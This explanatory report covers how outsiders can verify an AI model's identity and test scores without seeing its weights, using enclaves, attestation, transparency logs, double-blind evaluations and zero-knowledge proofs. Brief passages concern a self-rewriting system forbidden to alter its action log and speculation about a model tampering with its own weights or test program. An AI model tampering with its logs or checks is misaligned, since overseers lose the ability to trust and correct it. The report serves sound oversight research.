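# Measuring an AI system and its successors from outside by attestation, without access to their internals

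## What would an outsider measure, and what is attestation?

Remote attestation is a computer security technique in which a machine sends a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank whose systems might refuse to transact with a computer if they cannot establish its condition. In recent years researchers have applied the technique to AI models, where a regulator, customer or independent tester may want evidence about a model whose holder usually regards its contents as a trade secret. In this wider use, attestation means any signed or proved evidence, checkable from a distance, about what software ran and what it produced.

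For example, a developer might have an AI system that does clerical and programming tasks for customers and rewrites itself every week. The developer forbids the system to alter the log of its own actions, and an outside institute wants evidence that it does so in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. The institute isn't allowed to see the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). It could ask the developer to run a test and send the score, but it would have only the developer's word that the staff tested the system customers use, included every agreed task and reported the actual score. The score would also be out of date within a week, because the system would have rewritten itself.

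### The building blocks

A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint of a file. A public function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. Changing anything in the file, even one of a model's billions of weights, produces a string that looks unrelated to the old one. With modern functions, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share a digest. The digests in AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud service, are 384 bits long, or 96 characters in hexadecimal.

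A digital signature lets others check that the holder of a private key signed exactly this message. The signer keeps the private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to make the check. A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a key. Certificates form chains, so trust in one well-known key can extend to many others.

A commitment is a digest that someone publishes to fix a secret file without revealing it. If the developer publishes the digest of this week's weights on Monday, it cannot claim on Friday that some other file was the real one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for running a model on several parties' private data, uses commitments for both the weights and each party's input, on the grounds that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them. That is right in practice for a weights file but too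 strong for short secrets, because anyone who can list the likely wordings of a one-line prompt can hash each of them and compare the results with the published digest. Cryptographers therefore usually mix a random number into a short message before they commit to it.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a chip that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as prominent examples. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the server's operator cannot read it. The chip also holds a signing key that the operator cannot extract, and the manufacturer vouches for that key with a certificate. Attackers have defeated some of these protections, but the description that follows assumes they hold.

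The last component is a transparency log, a public record to which anyone entitled can add entries but from which nobody can remove one undetected. Whoever registers a signed statement gets a receipt proving that the log contains the statement. A good log also prevents equivocation, in which two readers see conflicting histories. If the developer gave the institute one digest for this week's model and its customers another, a shared log would expose the difference. *RFC 9943*, a standard for such logs by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, says that transparency does not stop a dishonest issuer but leaves a record that others can use to hold the issuer to account.

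### Remote attestation, step by step

The institute first challenges the machine by sending it a nonce, a random number that has never been used before, which the chip must include in the report it signs. Otherwise the developer could replay a report from last month. Birkholz and colleagues note that the nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the institute chose the number. The signed values may be older, because a machine can record them at start-up and sign them much later.

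Next comes the digest of the loaded software. In a typical start-up each layer hashes the next one before handing over control: the firmware hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and so on upwards. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, give the rule by which a security chip accumulates the results. It keeps a register with a value *v*, and when a new digest *w* arrives it replaces *v* with

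*u* = hash(*v* ‖ *w*),

where ‖ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every layer and on the order in which they loaded, and no software can wind the register back without a restart. AWS keeps separate registers for the whole software image, the operating-system core and the application, among others. When an operator starts one of its enclaves in debug mode, the report contains only zeros where the digests should be, and nobody can use it for attestation.

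For an AI system, the start-up digest covers too little. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs safety tests inside an enclave, and found that files as large as model weights had to be loaded after the enclave had started. The attested program therefore has to hash the weights itself and add the result to the report. The digest can also miss other things that shape behaviour. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, lists feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments, and thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely failure, because an adversary who finds one doesn't need to break the hash function.

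The chip then signs the report. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses enclaves to prove that a safety filter ran before a chatbot replied. The two main items in its report are *m*, the digest of the program, and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the report to a particular input *x* and result *r*. The program computes *d*, and since its code is public and *m* identifies that code, an outsider can rely on *d* having come from the real input and result. The developer's agent enters the enclave as a secret input and does not appear in the report.

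The institute now checks that the certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer, that the nonce is its own, that *d* matches the input and result it received, and that *m* appears on a list of approved values. It can compile that list itself if the program's source code is public. If not, it needs somebody else to vouch for the values. _PAL*M_ (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, called property attestation, in which a trusted authority states which digests correspond to a property of interest. The checks are good at catching crude tampering. Verification failed in all 10 attempts when Jin and colleagues altered a line of the filter's code, in all 100 when they altered a byte of the signed report, and in all 100 when they altered the reply shown to the user.

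Finally, a successful check lets the attested machine decrypt something. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model in encrypted form and sends the key only to devices that pass attestation. In AWS's version, the owner of a key lists the acceptable digests in a policy, and the key service refuses any enclave whose signed report does not match. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles the heavier AI requests from iPhones and Macs, uses attestation to protect the user's data instead. The phone encrypts a request so that only servers whose attested digests appear in a public transparency log can open it. The institute and the developer would need to protect both the model and the data sent to it. The developer would release the key to its weights, and the institute the key to its secret test tasks, each only after seeing that the enclave holds the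 program both have approved.

This exchange of keys also stops someone from attesting with one program and then communicating through another. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) point out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that this is possible unless attestation leaves the two sides with a shared secret.

Even a flawless exchange describes the machine at only one moment, and its state may change just after the chip signs. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as unavoidable; a verifier can only limit how old a report it will accept. According to Thomas and colleagues, if a machine runs for months and evidence is recorded only at start-up, that evidence misses any later attack. In their account, attestation reveals attacks but does not stop them.

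### Two senses of "measurement"

Engineers of trusted hardware use the word "measurement" for the digest *m*, which identifies a file. The institute wants a behavioural measurement, which estimates how often the system breaks a rule. This estimate comes from watching the system act and has a margin of error.

Haldar and colleagues wrote in 2004 that a remote party wants some assurance about a program's behaviour, but attestation gives it the identity of the executable and "says nothing about program behavior". To infer behaviour from identity, the remote party has to trust the vendor. The official vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues quote two definitions of attestation from published standards. One is about a digital signature over hardware-held measurements, and the other is about a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of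 specified requirements. A customer who hears that a model is "attested" may well assume that it has been shown to meet requirements when the developer has only a signature over measurements.

A digest by itself gives no information about a model's behaviour. Two models that differ in one harmless digit have digests as different as those of two unrelated programs. Comparing digests shows only whether two files are the same, so a digest can help an outsider learn how a model behaves only if someone has already studied an identical copy by other means.

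Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in Jin and colleagues' experiments, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a standard set of conversations. A user could hold a valid proof that the filter ran and still be reading unsafe content it had missed. Because the filter's code is public, a malicious developer could also practise against it until harmful replies got through. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as a proof of safety.

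The score can also vary when the file stays the same. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed version of Llama 3.1 on three different hardware set-ups, with 500 prompts per test. In the toxicity test, it gave toxic answers to 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of the prompts. They put the differences down to sampling, in which a language model picks each next word partly at random. The spread is only 0.7 percentage points, but that is about seven times the institute's limit of 0.1%.

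Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting behaviour directly. A trusted program would analyse or supervise the software on the remote party's behalf and sign its findings, for example that a component cannot open network connections. This works for conventional programs written in portable code with a visible structure. It works poorly for neural networks, because the executable performs much the same arithmetic whatever the model has learned. The behaviour depends on the weights, which nobody can yet read the way they read source code, so the trusted program mostly has to run a test instead. The signed document then contains both kinds of measurement, with digests that identify the model and the test and a score that measures behaviour. The signature certifies that the score came from running that test on that model, but how much the score reveals about the model's behaviour depends on the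 quality of the test.

### What "no access to internals" can mean

On the narrowest reading, an outsider sees only outputs. The institute sends tasks and reads the responses, as any customer could. With this black-box testing alone, the institute can't be sure which model is answering, because the developer could route the institute's tasks to a more careful model than the one it sells.

On a wider reading, the institute still sees only outputs but also holds a commitment, which is a digest of the model's weights from which it cannot learn how the model works. If an enclave report or a cryptographic proof ties each output to the digest, the institute can establish that the model it questioned on Monday is the one that answers customers on Friday. It needs the report or proof because anyone can print a digest next to an answer.

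The widest reading lets a sealed program handle the weights and release a limited answer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security devices attached to AI chips, describes tests in which the evaluator never sees the weights, the developer never sees the questions, and each side learns only the final result. Keeping the questions secret matters because a developer who knew them could train the model to behave well on those questions alone. A sealed program could also inspect the activations for signs of a hidden rule and report only "found" or "not found". That would be white-box testing, even though nobody outside the company had seen the weights.

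Outputs alone, and outputs with a commitment, satisfy the condition strictly because the institute's staff and code both stay outside. The sealed program satisfies it only loosely, because code that the institute wrote or approved handles the internals and releases results that depend on them. The developer can limit the leak, since *k* yes-or-no answers can reveal at most *k* bits about the weights, but a program that answers every week keeps adding to the total. Much of the disagreement about whether outsiders can do without access comes from people having different arrangements in mind.

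### Four claims, and a system that will not keep still

To give the institute what it asked for, a scheme has to join four claims:

1. The test ran on this particular model.
2. The agreed test ran, complete and unaltered.
3. The result supports a stated conclusion about behaviour, here a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 tasks.
4. The conclusion still holds for the system now running.

Attestation is strongest at establishing which model was tested and which test was run. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test data, binds them all to one score, and publishes the signed result in a transparency log. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on checking what cloud providers do when they fine-tune or run a model, distinguishes validating behaviour from guaranteeing the process that ran, and the protocol does the latter.

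The conclusion about behaviour needs statistics and an argument that the test tasks resemble real ones. Even with signed test results, a system that broke the rule once in 300 tasks on average, more than three times the permitted rate, would complete 500 independent tasks without a failure nearly one time in five.

The audit's conclusion may no longer hold if anything has changed since. To detect changes, Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave that serves customers hash its model on loading and abort if the digest differs from the audited one. This check is enough for a model that stays the same, and the designs now in use are built to keep it the same. Apple's servers accept no new code while running, and they delete each user's data after replying. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* starts every session in a fresh enclave with empty memory.

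For the institute, a successor is any later version of the developer's system that might act differently. New weights are the most obvious case, but the developer may also revise the code around the model, reword the standing instructions that precede every task, or give the system a new tool, such as permission to send e-mail. The system may also write notes to itself and read them the next day, so that its stored memory changes after every task while the weights stay the same. A digest of the weights alone would detect only a change in the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* binds the standing instructions into its evidence along with the model and the inputs, but the institute would need an attestation that covers tools and memory as well.

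With wider coverage, every change produces a digest that nobody has approved. Haldar and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary software updates. A list of approved programs can keep up when one version follows another, but when users can apply any subset of the available patches, the number of possible programs grows exponentially. Ten independent patches allow 1,024 combinations. The weekly rewrites come one at a time, but each is still an unknown file, and the institute must reject it, test it afresh, or find a reason to let evidence about last week's version count for this one.

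## How can a model be tested without showing its weights?

To test each week's version, the institute and the developer need to run the model on the secret tasks without the institute seeing the weights or the developer seeing the tasks. They can do this inside an enclave. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based computing, calls this arrangement a verifiable clean room. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues, set out a full protocol of this kind a year earlier, with three enclave sessions that prepare the model, test it, and then use it to answer customers.

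### From encrypted weights to a signed score

Each session begins with an exchange of keys. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it. The chip signs a report containing the public key and the digests of the loaded software, and the enclave publishes it. The developer checks the signature and compares the digests with those of the agreed image. If they match, the developer's computer generates a one-time key, encrypts the weights with it, encrypts the one-time key with the enclave's public key, and sends both. The cloud company that carries the files sees only encrypted data. It can't substitute its own public key, because the chip's signature would not cover it.

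Preparation is an optional step for models that are too large for the enclave that will test them. The enclave can quantize the weights, storing each number with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. It hashes the full and compressed models, the chip signs the two hashes as a pair, and the developer gets the compressed model back in encrypted form. The signed pair goes into a transparency log, where anyone can see that the compressed model came from the full one by the published procedure, though this doesn't show that the two behave alike.

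In the audit session, the developer uploads its weights and the institute uploads its test code and test data, each side encrypting its files with its own one-time key. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test inside a sandbox, which prevents the model and the test code from interfering with the surrounding program or with digests it has already recorded. The test outputs only a single aggregate result. The enclave hashes the weights, hashes the test code and data together, has the chip sign the digests, publishes the signed report and the result, and shuts down.

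Schnabl and colleagues write that the signed report binds the result to the digests, but in their pseudocode the chip signs only the digests of the model and the audit, and the enclave publishes the result next to the signed report. A programmer who followed the pseudocode exactly would produce proof that this test ran on this model, but anyone who passed the score along could change it. An outsider who checked only that the signature was valid would miss this gap. It is easy to fix by including the result in the signed data, as the pseudocode for the serving session already does.

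The serving session links the replies customers receive to the audit. A new enclave downloads the earlier signed reports from the log and includes them in its own opening report, so a customer can see which audit applies before sending a prompt. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the enclave checks their digest against the audited one. The customer then sends an encrypted prompt. The chip signs a final report covering the digest of the weights, the prompt, the reply and the audit result, and the enclave encrypts the reply and the report so that only the customer can read them.

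Nothing about the conversation becomes public unless the customer wants it to. A customer who receives a harmful reply can show the signed report to a regulator as proof that the reply came from a model with a good score. Such reports would give the institute a second source of evidence, from real use. Developers also have reasons to want these signatures, such as detecting tampering by insiders. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would make outputs attributable to a specific set of weights.

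The protocol has gaps that its designers acknowledge. The published version does not protect against replayed messages or replace old keys, and a real service would need to do both. Customers might also reconstruct parts of the model from its answers, which encrypting the weights does not prevent.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the protocol on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They took 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered summarising news articles, answering multiple-choice questions and responding to users without toxic language. The prototype's enclaves had to run the model on an ordinary processor, so the researchers compared the prototype with two setups outside an enclave. One ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors, and the other ran an uncompressed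 version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that large models normally run on. Speeds are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
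| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues say in their introduction that using an enclave costs 2.2 times as much as using ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as using GPUs. The first figure is right, since the enclave cost $5.80 and the ordinary processor cost $2.61. The second is wrong because it divides the ordinary processor's cost, rather than the enclave's, by the GPU's cost of $0.12. The enclave actually cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their evaluation correctly uses 21.7 for the cost of working without a GPU, but their conclusion repeats the mistake.

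The enclave itself causes little of this overhead. When both machines had four cores, the protected one ran only 10% slower. It cost twice as much per hour because the enclave needed a larger machine, part of which stays reserved for the host system. Most of the remaining difference comes from the missing GPU. Schnabl and colleagues guessed that a version with GPU enclaves might bring the overhead down to about 5 times.

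The lower accuracy has little to do with the enclave either. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% outside the enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the GPU's 58.9% to compression and the compressed model's shorter input limit. Some of the lost marks came from answers in a format the scoring program could not read. Excluding these raises the enclave's score from 51.4% to 57.4%.

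### The margin of error in 500 prompts

A signed score of 51.4% is still an estimate from a sample. If the prompts are independent draws from the questions the model might meet, the standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* prompts is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which for 51.4% and 500 prompts comes to 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so the model's accuracy over all such questions could plausibly lie anywhere between 47% and 56%. The drop from the GPU to the enclave is just as loose. If one treats the two runs as separate samples, the 7.5-point gap could be as small as 1 point or as large as 14.

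Rare events are harder to measure precisely. The 2.4% toxicity rate measured in the enclave comes from 12 toxic responses out of 500. The exact 95% interval runs from roughly 1.2% to 4.2%, so the highest plausible rate is more than three times the lowest. Schnabl and colleagues also counted toxic responses at three levels of compression and found 10, 12 and 11 in 500. They suggest that even aggressive compression might have a minimal effect on toxicity. That may be true, but a test with counts this small could easily miss a fairly large effect.

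Only a longer test can narrow these intervals, with or without attestation. The formula also covers only sampling error. It assumes that the prompts resemble real use and that the grading is correct, and neither is a safe assumption. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a widely used safety test called AILuminate and warns that the choice of prompts and automatic grading cause considerable variance in its results.

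The institute's limit is 1 violation in 1,000 tasks, or 0.1%. If it ran 500 tasks and saw no violations, it could rule out only rates above about 0.6%, six times the limit, at 95% confidence. That rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the institute would need about 3,000 tasks without a violation.

The enclave's speed matters at this scale. If each task takes 1,000 tokens, 3,000 tasks need 3 million. One machine like the Nitro prototype would take 19 days to produce them, while the GPU would take about four hours. The developer would have replaced the tested version at least twice before the result arrived. For a model this small, the bill of about $174 is affordable, and the institute could rent 20 machines and finish in a day. A processor-only enclave isn't practical for a large model that works for hours on each task, so the test has to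 run on protected GPUs.

### From a rehearsal in 2024 to a proprietary model in 2026

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried a protected GPU in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets organisations compute on data they don't share. The trial used public stand-ins for everything secret: GPT-2, an old model, for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the British government's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, the whole process, including writing and approving the computation, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

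The first test with real secrets on both sides followed in August 2026, when two outside bodies tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain why they wanted to hide the questions from Google. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model over the internet gives its owner the prompts in readable form, and the prompts may then end up in the next round of training, by accident or on purpose. They read earlier research as showing that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models examined. The company could instead give the evaluator its weights, but they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's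 weights in readable form to protect a test.

An enclave alone protects one user from the company that owns the machine. A secret test has two users, who also need protection from each other. This is simple if both can read all the code. For example, two millionaires can use an enclave to find out which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They read the enclave's program and check its digest, then send in their balances. The program announces who is richer and deletes everything else. In a test of a commercial model, however, the code that runs the model is a trade secret, and the evaluator may also want to hide its grading code. Hidden code could copy the test questions and send them out.

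Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that any program can be broken down into steps too basic to be secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. The developer may black out the sensitive parts of its code. A checking tool then certifies that the blacked-out parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can't read those parts but has good reason to think they can't leak its questions. The evaluator may also black out parts of its own code on the same terms.

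One side rents the enclave, but this gives that side no special power except to switch the machine off. Each side asks for the signed digests of the software. Each may also upload a mock version of its model or test, with the same interface as the real one, so that the other can write code against it. Then both upload the real files and their partly blacked-out code, and review what the other has sent. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and it releases the result to the side they agreed on beforehand.

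AVERI took its prompts from a reserve of AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. Their topics included weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons says the full AILuminate benchmark has over 24,000 test prompts in twelve hazard categories. The Singapore institute wrote its own prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI ran its test on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Only AVERI decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses to them.

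AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment with some small-scale figures, according to Carly Tryens in AVERI's own account of the pilot, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises. No score was published. Trask and colleagues describe neither a public digest of the weights nor anything like the serving session in *Attestable Audits*, so a customer cannot check that the Gemini model answering today is the one AVERI tested. The pilot focused on keeping the questions secret and addressed little of what the institute would need to convince anyone else. The model tested was also not Google's strongest. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, about 13 months before the announcement, and MINT Research notes that Google had introduced the model as the fastest and cheapest in its family.

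Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Rebuilding Gemini from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary code went into the enclave without anyone inspecting it or checking it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy and compare digests, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

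All three shortcomings involve Google, which developed the model, operated the cloud, wrote the code that nobody outside could check, and vouched for the enclave. In the general design, the cloud operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to read the secrets, which is reassuring when the operator has no stake in the test. In the pilot, however, the operator was the party from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. The earlier rehearsal separated the roles better because it ran in the cloud of Microsoft, which had no stake in the outcome. There is no sign that Google tried to look at the test prompts, but when Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see" them, the claim is stronger than the set-up allows. Google risked very little, because its weights never left its own cloud.

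Money is a smaller worry here. MINT Research quotes Miles Brundage, AVERI's director, as saying that AVERI took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that the method could one day contain a model that tampers with its own weights or with the program testing it, because the digest would stop matching and the machine would halt. A digest taken only at start-up would miss such changes, so an attested program would have to keep hashing the files while the model ran. Even then, a system that is supposed to rewrite itself would cause a mismatch every time it did.

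### Joining steps between several parties

Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, say their method adds less than 5% computing overhead. They say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. The institute would have to repeat that work for each new arrangement of parties. *Attestable Audits* assumes one developer, one auditor and a fixed order of steps, but a real audit might involve a developer with weights, a benchmark company with questions, a second laboratory with a grading model, and a regulator that wants to see only whether the system passed.

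*Cove*, a framework presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is meant for such cases. Its designers say that earlier projects built a custom protocol for each kind of audit and had to re-establish the chain of trust whenever the parties, files or assumptions changed. They instead treat each attested computation as a building block that can be joined with others into workflows that several parties can reuse.

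*Attestable Audits* joins its three sessions by comparing signed digests. The preparation session signs a digest of the compressed model it outputs, and the audit session signs a digest of the model it tested. If the two digests match and both reports come from approved software, an outsider can conclude that the audit tested the file that preparation produced, without seeing the file or watching either session. The same comparison links the audit to the serving session. Schnabl and colleagues designed these links by hand for one sequence of sessions, whereas Cove's users would put together their own.

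Cove's designers describe three applications of increasing complexity. The first serves answers from a model with an attested capability, the second runs a confidential benchmark much like the audit above, and the third, bilateral capability verification, lets two parties verify capabilities to each other. The designers have published the code and demonstrated the benchmark workflow from end to end on Intel's enclaves. This approach would suit a system that changes every week, because the institute and the developer could approve a workflow once and run it on each new set of weights, as long as the test code and the rules for releasing results stayed the same.

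Communication between the blocks is a weak point of enclaves in general. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharing is caring* that an enclave attests the code it started with but neither restricts nor attests the channels it shares with other enclaves or with the host machine. Secrecy then depends on every piece of code that touches a channel, and one mistake can leak the data. They consider this untenable for AI agents that write new code as they run, because nobody can review that code in advance. Thijsman and colleagues propose a partial remedy in *2cVM*. The parties agree beforehand on how their components may interact and record this in a document, which the design ties to the attested state of the machine so that nobody can alter it during the run. A self-modifying system could then rewrite its own component, but it couldn't open a new channel to the outside.

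### How large a model fits

The other limit Schnabl and colleagues ran into was size. They wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs could not yet work together, so a test had to fit on one chip. The H100 in the Google pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion weights at 8 bits (one byte) each. In practice it holds fewer, because the chip also needs memory for the text it is processing.

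By mid-2026, a protected test could use a whole machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight linked B200 GPUs with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or 1,464 gigabytes in all. The largest model was a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters at 8 bits, which fills a little over a quarter of that memory. If nothing else needed the space, the machine could hold a model with about 1.4 trillion parameters at 8 bits, or twice as many at 4 bits, though these limits are calculated from memory size rather than tested.

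The protection slowed the models much less than the Nitro prototype would suggest, by about 1–3% on well-configured machines. With standard software and no adjustments, the slowdown reached 30–40%, mainly because the GPU sat idle while encrypted data moved to and from the main processor. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have an interest in low figures. But their method is sound, because they ran each model twice on the same machine and changed only whether the protection was on.

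The performance loss also depends on the kind of test. When several GPUs share a model, they must encrypt the data they exchange, and much of that exchange happens while they read the prompt. The loss is therefore a smaller share of the total work when the answer is long. In one series of runs with 1,024-token prompts, it fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers. A multiple-choice test, where the model reads a long question and replies with one letter, is thus among the tests that lose more performance when run in secret, although a 14% loss is still trivial compared with a factor of 48.

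Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed. They did not time attestation or start-up, and they did not test models spread over several machines, which the largest models may need. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to outgrow single machines as they pass trillions of parameters, and name protected clusters as their next milestone. NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet with 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, extends the protection across the entire cabinet, and VentureBeat describes it as the first product of that size to do so. Larger clusters also give an attacker more to observe. The organisers of the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model, and encrypting the messages does not by itself hide their timing.

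## Can proofs, re-running or statistics replace the trusted chip?

Anyone who relies on a signed score from an enclave also relies on the chip's manufacturer. The institute could avoid this by asking the developer for a mathematical proof of the computation, having someone rerun it, or comparing samples of the system's answers with answers from a known copy.

### Turning a model into equations

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. To prove what a neural network computed, the developer first rewrites it as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Each step becomes an equation. An artificial neuron with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ gives three of them:

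*a* = *w*₁*x*₁, *b* = *w*₂*x*₂, *y* = *a* + *b*.

Steps other than sums and products, such as exponentials, become lookups in a table of permitted input-output pairs. The developer's software fills in and commits to every value, including the weights, then must show that the values satisfy every equation.

Nobody could check these equations one at a time. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system for language models in which a single text of 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion values. Proof systems instead check many equations at once with random numbers. An old trick for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) shows why this works. To check that *C* = *AB*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns, the reader picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

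*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while computing *AB* by the school method takes *n*³. If *C* is wrong and each number in *r* comes from *q* equally likely values, the test passes with probability at most 1/*q*. Modern systems extend the idea to a whole model and let the reader check it without seeing the matrices. The developer's software derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has already committed to, so it can't adjust the committed values after learning which test they must pass.

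The arithmetic in these systems wraps around at a prime number *p*, as hours wrap around at 12. Solberg uses a *p* of about 2.1 billion because numbers of that size are fast to compute with. If a sum could exceed *p*, a cheat could substitute false values that agree with the true ones only after wrapping. Solberg therefore adds limits that keep both sides of every equation below *p*.

### From single answers to a proved score

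South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, first applied such proofs to test scores for arbitrary models. Their software converts a model into a circuit and generates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The developer then runs the model *f* on each test question *x*ᵢ and publishes

(*x*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ), πᵢ, *H*(*W*)),

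where *H*(*W*) is the digest of the weights and πᵢ is a proof that the model with those weights gave that answer. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the correct ones and work out the score. The digest must be the same for every question, so the developer can't use a different model for each.

Publishing all the answers has a drawback, because a competitor could train an imitation on them. The developer can instead build another circuit that checks all *N* proofs, marks the answers and outputs only one combined proof Π, the digest, and the score

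(1/*N*) × (number of *i* for which *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. This hides the answers but also hides patterns that the developer didn't choose to report. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system with a good overall score that works much better on white and male faces.

The same keys can be used after the test. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from a model with the same digest as the one tested. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove", because the customer gets the answer at once and a proof later, only if they ask for it.

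The proofs hide the weights from the institute, but the developer still sees the test tasks because it must run the model on them. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet so that nobody trains on it, but this wouldn't hide the questions from a developer that makes the proofs itself. If the institute sent the tasks only after the developer had committed to this week's weights, the developer couldn't train that version on them. It could still train next week's version on them, so the institute would need new tasks every week. An enclave can keep the tasks secret from the developer, so the institute could reuse them for later versions.

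The design also assumes that nobody kept the secret number used to generate the public parameters its proofs need, since anyone who had it could forge proofs. The usual safeguard is a ceremony in which many people each contribute part of the secret and then destroy their part, which is safe if at least one of them is honest. Sable needs no such ceremony because it relies on hash functions.

### How fast proofs have become

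In 2024 South and colleagues took 46 minutes to prove one inference of a toy language model with 250,000 weights, and the key for making the proof took up 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took under 3 seconds. Their software was built to handle any kind of model. According to Solberg, zkLLM, a system from the same year designed for language models, could prove an inference in under fifteen minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights.

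Proving has become much faster since then. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved an inference of GPT-2, about 470 times the size of South and colleagues' toy model, in under 25 seconds. A preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues from the same year gave a time per token for a model with 8 billion weights, as Polyhedra Network's *zkPyTorch* describes. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved every token of an answer instead of a single one. The start-up Attestable announced much higher speeds in August, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* examines the technical post behind them. Anthropic released its own prover, FlashProve, in November.

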